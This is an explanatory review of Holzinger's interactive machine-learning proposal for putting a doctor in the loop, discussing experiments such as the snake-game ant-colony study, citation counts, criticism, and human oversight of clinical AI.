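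The result depends on the expert's answers matching the best k-means clustering, which is itself hard to compute, so a doctor is unlikely to know it. She may well know which patients have the same disease, and the program can then recover her grouping efficiently if the groups are well separated. But her grouping need not minimise any particular objective, so the program would be learning her judgement instead of solving the original problem.

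Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Approximate Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (2017) drops the margin requirement and finds a clustering close to the best, using a number of questions that doesn't depend on the dataset's size. *Relaxed Oracles for Semi-Supervised Clustering* (2017) lets the expert answer "not sure" when, for example, two patients from different clusters are very similar. *Metric k-clustering using only Weak Comparison Oracles* (2026) uses comparisons of distances, which it describes as more practical than queries that must return the correct clusters. It suggests a large language model as the helper and assumes some of the answers will be wrong.

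One wrong answer from the helper can cause many errors. In the boundary search, a mistaken "yes" to the first question could put half of the patients into one cluster. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, analysed how such errors spread when a program asks whether two records refer to the same thing and skips any question that earlier answers settle. Suppose 100 records all belong to one patient. If the program links them in a chain and the helper wrongly says "different" at the middle link, the records split into two groups of 50, and 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong. If the program compares one record with each of the others first, a single wrong answer separates only one record, and 99 pairs are wrong. Both methods take 99 questions if all the answers are right, so a designer can limit the damage from a fallible doctor just by choosing the order of the questions.

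### The snake game

Holzinger's group tested a helper who doesn't know the answer. They used the travelling-salesman problem and ant-colony search, a method loosely based on how ants find short paths by following scent trails. Artificial ants repeatedly build tours of all the cities. An ant at city $i$ chooses the next city $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\tau_{ij}/d_{ij}^{2}}{\sum_{l}\tau_{il}/d_{il}^{2}}$$

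where $d$ is distance, $\tau$ is the amount of "pheromone" on the connection (called an edge), and the sum covers the cities that the ant hasn't visited yet. After each round, a little pheromone evaporates everywhere and the algorithm adds some to the edges of a good tour. Later ants therefore tend to reuse those edges, while still trying others.

In the experiment, which the group published in 2018, people influenced the ants by playing a game called Traveling Snakesman. Each city appeared as an apple, and the player steered a snake to eat them all as fast as possible. Whenever the snake reached an apple, the program multiplied the pheromone on the edge it had just travelled by 5 and ran five more rounds of ant-colony search. An ant choosing between a city at distance 1 and another at distance 2, with equal pheromone on both edges, goes to the farther city 20% of the time. If a player has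 just travelled to the farther city, this rises to 56%.

Twenty-six students played 95 games on three preset maps. For each game, the researchers also ran the algorithm separately without a player.

| Level | Mean tour without a player (millions of units) | Mean tour with a player (millions of units) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 | 4.38 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 36.28 | 35.84 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 44.25 | 43.23 | 2.3% |

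The differences were statistically significant on all three levels, but on level 2 the gain was only about half the typical variation between runs. The group reports improvements of 0.08 to 0.14, but these are on a rescaled range and don't mean the tours were 8% to 14% shorter. On two of the three levels, the shortest tour came from a game with a player. The players' own tours were longer than those the algorithm found with their help, so the players supplied useful hints and the algorithm improved on them.

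The choice of the factor 5 weakens this evidence. The researchers first tried doubling the pheromone, which had no significant effect. They then tried several other values and settled on 5, because larger values made the results worse again. If they chose 5 using the same three maps, the reported significance is overstated.

It is also unclear whether the hints had to come from a person. Holzinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people usually moved to the nearest remaining city on such maps, apparently within a rough plan of the tour's overall shape. A simple program could propose a tour in a similar way and strengthen the same edges. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't separate the effect of human insight from the benefit of giving the ants any reasonable starting tour. The researchers also didn't compare their results with an exact solver's, which would have shown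 how far the tours were from the shortest possible and whether the ants were a sensible choice for maps of this size.

The experiment provides even less evidence about medicine. The players were students, the maps contained no medical data, and the algorithm knew every distance from the start. Holzinger's main reason for involving a doctor is a shortage of examples, and the experiment had no such shortage.

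The group had described two related designs before. In *Towards interactive Machine Learning (iML)*, Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2016) let a person manipulate an ant-colony algorithm on the same problem. In the 2017 preprint, the person sets the probability that an ant makes a particular move, without changing the pheromone. In its worked example, an ant would go to cities A, B, D and E with probabilities of 30%, 40%, 10% and 20%. The user sets B to 50% and E to 10%, and the ant's own rule divides the remaining 40% between A and D, which keep their 30% and 10%. The preprint concludes that the approach can improve current methods, but it reports no comparison of tour lengths with and without a person.

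### Earlier human-guided search

In the preprint, Holzinger and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their work is the first attempt to bring "totally external guidance" into a working solving process, and the group made a similar claim for the snake game. People had guided search algorithms before, though using a game to collect the guidance may have been new. In the early 1970s, Krolak and co-workers had a person and a computer jointly solve travelling-salesman problems with 100 to 200 points. Louis and Tang let users split large travelling-salesman problems into parts for a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by combining and mutating them. The closest precedent, from 2007, is *Human-Guided Enhancement of a Stochastic Local Search*, in which Sreevalsan-Nair, Verhoeven and colleagues let users view and adjust the pheromone itself to help an ant-colony algorithm find short paths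 in three dimensions faster.

Researchers at Mitsubishi Electric had studied human guidance systematically since about 2000, starting with *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000). *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) reviews the project. Users could change a solution by hand, return to an earlier one, or freeze the parts that looked good and let the computer search the rest. In one experiment, four students trained for two to four hours and then guided searches for ten minutes each. On a variant of the travelling-salesman problem in which a driver delivers as many packages as possible within a maximum distance, the same algorithm without guidance needed 61 minutes on average to match the students' results. On another task, untangling the lines in a diagram, it needed 79 minutes.

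These effects are much larger than those in the snake game, but they come from only four students. The advantage faded when the unguided algorithm had more time. On the delivery task, guided search won 16 of 20 comparisons when the unguided algorithm also had ten minutes, but only 4 of 20 when it had two and a half hours. Human help that saves an hour of computing is useful in an emergency, but much less useful if the hospital can leave the program running overnight.

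In protein folding, by contrast, Klau and colleagues report that users found it hard to guide the search, even in a simplified version of the problem with two kinds of amino acid on a flat grid. But while making it easier for users to move the chain by hand, the researchers invented a new kind of move, in which shifting one amino acid pulls others along. When they added this move to the automatic algorithm, it found the best solutions known at the time for the three longest test chains. Human insight improved the design of the algorithm, and nobody had to guide the search afterwards.

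An independent study gives clearer evidence that people can steer an algorithm while it runs. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, had 21 people help a program find the highest point of a curve. The program chose positions, and the participants reported the curve's height at each one. They could see the whole curve and could give false answers. If the program kept choosing positions near a minor peak, for example, an exaggerated answer elsewhere could move its search towards the highest one. With their help, the program scored higher and improved faster than it did with truthful answers alone. Moderate exaggeration seemed to work best.

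The participants knew the answer, like the expert in the clustering theorem, and finding a peak on a single curve is not an NP-hard problem. But they also had to understand what the program would do with their answers. The screen showed them the program's current estimate of the curve and the uncertainty of that estimate, and in a small pilot without this display, people steered the program much less well. This supports Holzinger's hope for a "glass-box" better than his group's own experiment does, since the snake players didn't know they were influencing an algorithm.

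## How often has the paper been cited, and what criticism has it drawn?

In May 2026, OpenAlex, a free index of research, listed 862 citations of Holzinger's 2016 article. Crossref, the registry where publishers record their articles, listed 713. Crossref counts a citation only if the citing work's publisher has deposited its reference list and the entry matches the cited article. OpenAlex also draws on preprint servers, university repositories and other sources, so it includes citations that Crossref misses. It may also count a work twice if it lists the preprint and the journal version separately.

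The article received 38 citations in 2016, a peak of 138 in 2021, and 85 in 2025. Some decline is normal at that age, and researchers who want a survey of the field can now cite newer and longer ones. OpenAlex also gives the article a field-weighted score of about 98. The score is

$$\frac{\text{citations the article received}}{\text{average for articles of the same field, year and type}}$$

so an average article scores 1. OpenAlex calculates it over the year of publication and the following three years, which means that Holzinger's article had about 98 times the average by the end of 2019. The score leaves out the 2021 peak. It also measures only attention, since an author who cites an article may not have tested its claims or even agree with them.

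### What authors cite it for

Other research groups have cited the article for different reasons. *Human–Machine Collaborative Learning for Streaming Data-Driven Scenarios* credits Holzinger with formally defining interactive machine learning (iML). Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, cite his warning that experiments with people are hard to repeat. Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, list the article among earlier surveys and summarise its three medical examples. The definition is probably the easiest part to reuse because it doesn't depend on any experimental result.

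Holzinger's group has repeated the small-data argument. *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2022) applies it to farmers and foresters, and reuses the 2016 article's description of full automation as pressing a button and waiting. The group's 2017 preprint and its snake-game experiment develop the same programme. The citation totals include self-citations, but these works are too few to estimate their share.

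The 2022 article also gives the expert a more specific job, which is to define the "prior". In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity $\theta$ before seeing the data $D$, and the data then update it:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Suppose a surgeon expects a complication in about 10% of operations, and is as confident as if she had seen it in 2 of 20 patients. If 2 of the next 5 patients have the complication, the rate based on those five alone is 40%. Combining them with her prior gives 4 out of 25, or 16%. Her experience makes a big difference when there are only five new patients. But as with the human kernel, she could supply that experience before the program starts.

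### Criticism of the article

No full-length rebuttal of the article seems to exist. The clearest criticism that mentions it by name is a single remark by Maadi and colleagues, who write that it "does not present a general framework" for human–AI interaction in medical machine learning. They also find gaps in other surveys, as reviewers often do to justify a new review. The remark is accurate, although Holzinger described the article as only a brief introduction. His diagram shows that doctors can intervene during learning, but it gives little guidance on which tasks to assign them.

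Maadi and colleagues divide the work into preparing data, building the model, and evaluating and refining it. In one of their examples, doctors use a program that searches for medical images similar to a new patient's. A doctor who crops an image to the region that matters indirectly changes the program's parameters without needing to know them. This resembles Holzinger's pipeline D and suggests that the design of the screen may matter as much as the learning algorithm.

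The objections in the previous sections to the definition, the small-data argument and the claim about NP-hard problems rest mostly on work done for other purposes. Most of what reviewers have written about evaluation and about the cost and errors of experts was not about Holzinger's proposal either, although it applies to it.

### Evaluation and replication

Holzinger anticipated much of this criticism. He conceded that the evidence for iML was thin and called its experiments "very difficult or even impossible to replicate", since people can't be copied. He also noted that methods relying on experts are limited by how accurate and reliable the experts' knowledge is, and by how well it transfers to new tasks.

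The evidence was still uneven two years later. Boukhelifa and colleagues reviewed 19 interactive systems from papers published between 2012 and 2017. They chose papers on visualisation and human–computer interaction because they expected researchers in those fields to look beyond the algorithm's performance. Even so, most of the papers evaluated only one aspect of the system, such as speed or user satisfaction. Few examined in detail how well the person and the program worked together.

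Some of the studies compared an interactive system with an alternative, but they were often small. One tested a video search tool on three people, who did better with it than with an ordinary player. Another had twelve people create groups of contacts on a social network. Searching by hand worked well for small groups, and the interactive program worked best for large and varied ones. Neither study involved medicine. In 2021, Maadi and colleagues still found relatively few medical studies and described evaluating systems with people in them as an open challenge. Academia Europaea's page *Andreas Holzinger* lists a 2016 article on brain aneurysms as a "clinical proof-of-concept of the doctor-in-the-loop", but a proof of concept can show that an approach works without showing that it works better than an automatic one.

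Holzinger's worry about replication seems exaggerated. Medical researchers can't copy patients either, yet they repeat drug trials by recruiting new patients from a similar population. Researchers could do the same with doctors. What matters is how many doctors they recruit. If each of $m$ doctors guides the algorithm $n$ times, the uncertainty (standard error) of the average benefit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{mn}}$$

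where $\sigma_d$ is the variation between doctors and $\sigma_r$ is the variation between one doctor's runs. Suppose both are 5 percentage points. A hundred runs with one doctor leave an uncertainty of 5.0 points about the benefit for doctors in general, and five runs with each of twenty doctors reduce it to 1.2. Repeating the experiment with the same doctor barely helps.

Boukhelifa and colleagues make a related distinction between what other researchers can reproduce and what they can reuse. In their studies, experts explored their own data and so reached different findings. Other researchers can't reproduce those findings, but they can reuse the tasks, their order and the method of scoring the insights. In another of their studies, people rated charts to guide a program towards a hidden pattern, and those who rated more consistently seemed to find it faster. Reporting only the average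 result would hide such differences between users.

An expert's satisfaction can also be a misleading measure of success. Maadi and colleagues describe systems that an expert keeps correcting until satisfied, and others that researchers judge partly by the expert's satisfaction. A doctor may be satisfied because the program's answers now match her own, even if both are wrong. Holzinger had warned in his German article that users favour patterns they already know. To detect shared errors, researchers need cases that the doctor did not see while training the program, with diagnoses from someone else or from a later laboratory test.

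### The cost and quality of expert help

An expert's time is expensive, and iML can require a lot of it. Maadi and colleagues say that having experts prepare medical training data is very time-consuming and costly. Boukhelifa and colleagues discuss the "user bottleneck", in which people tire because they work much more slowly than the program. Developers can have the program ask fewer questions or learn to predict the user's answers, but predicting the answers gradually replaces the person with a model.

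In the user study for *MEDebiaser* (2025), a system that lets doctors correct biases in medical image classifiers, one participant worried about how much annotation it would take to improve the model. The system's developers agreed that annotating can be taxing for physicians, and suggested that a program could extend existing annotations to new images for doctors to review. That would save time, but doctors would then be reviewing annotations instead of making them, and may overlook mistakes that seem plausible.

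Active learning can save effort when the task suits it. *Machine learning to optimize literature screening in medical guideline development* describes programs that learn from a reviewer's decisions which research abstracts are relevant and choose which to show next. They reduced the number of abstracts to be screened by 50–75%. But their performance depended directly on the quality of the human input, so a careless reviewer could lose much of the benefit.

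Holzinger suggested combining doctors with crowdsourcing, in which many people contribute small pieces of work, but Maadi and colleagues write that ordinary people generally can't prepare medical data, because the work requires expertise and the records are private. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) raises the more basic question of how machine-learning researchers decide who counts as an expert. A recently qualified doctor and a specialist in one rare disease are both experts compared with the public, but they might steer an algorithm in different directions. Anyone testing Holzinger's proposal would have to specify which kind of expert it needs.

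### From learning to oversight

In the title of his 2016 paper, Holzinger asks when "we need the human-in-the-loop" without specifying which loop. He meant the learning loop, but many readers would now take the question to be about human oversight. *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability* uses the phrase in this second sense, for systems that assist clinicians "while the final decision remains under human control".

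The law has given this meaning more weight. Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, defines oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to reduce risks. In a legal talk included in the report, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg uses "human in the loop" to mean a person's approval of an AI system's output. She explains that the Act requires someone who can intervene while the system is in use, for instance by stopping it or overriding its output. Having a doctor help train a program would not meet this requirement unless she or someone else could also intervene during its use.

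Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that even finished systems are often wrongly called human-in-the-loop. They would call a system AI-in-the-loop if a doctor makes the decisions and a program supports her. They complain that researchers often focus on the program's performance and neglect the expert's part in the result.

Holzinger's own work moved in the same direction. In 2016 he called learning without a human in the loop the ultimate goal. By 2022, he and his colleagues wanted AI to augment people rather than replace them, and gave ethical and legal reasons against full automation in some applications. A biographical note on Holzinger in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* describes his aim as putting "the human-in-control of AI". Better algorithms could remove the need for a doctor that he described in 2016,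 but they might not remove the later ethical and legal objections.

### Doctors working with finished systems

Adding a person to a finished system doesn't reliably improve it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical combination would rank at about the 41st percentile among results from the better partner alone.

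Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when people alone outperformed the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone outperformed people. For example, if a program answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor overrules it 12 times, correcting 4 errors but spoiling 8 correct answers, the combined score falls to 86. She improves on the program only if she is right more than half the times she overrules it, which becomes harder as the program makes fewer mistakes.

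In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone.

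Breast screening provides stronger evidence because it has been studied in real patients. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The program marked suspicious areas and estimated each woman's risk, and only the scans with the highest risk scores went to two radiologists. In the 2025 results, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and needed 44% fewer readings. In 2026, the researchers reported 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds with AI and 1.76 without it, which met their criterion for AI screening being no worse. The trial did not test the AI without radiologists, so it can't show how much they contributed.

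Working with AI may also weaken the skills that oversight requires. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall.

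None of these studies lets a doctor influence an algorithm while it learns, so they neither support nor refute Holzinger's 2016 proposal. He wanted a doctor involved because algorithms could not yet manage without one. The studies are more relevant to his later concern that people might not be able to keep up with algorithms. *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (2024), an editorial he wrote with colleagues, warns that complex neural networks and generative AI undermine people's ability to understand systems and make decisions about them. It concludes that complete oversight "may no longer be viable in certain contexts", but that well-chosen interventions and trustworthy design can preserve accountability and safety.
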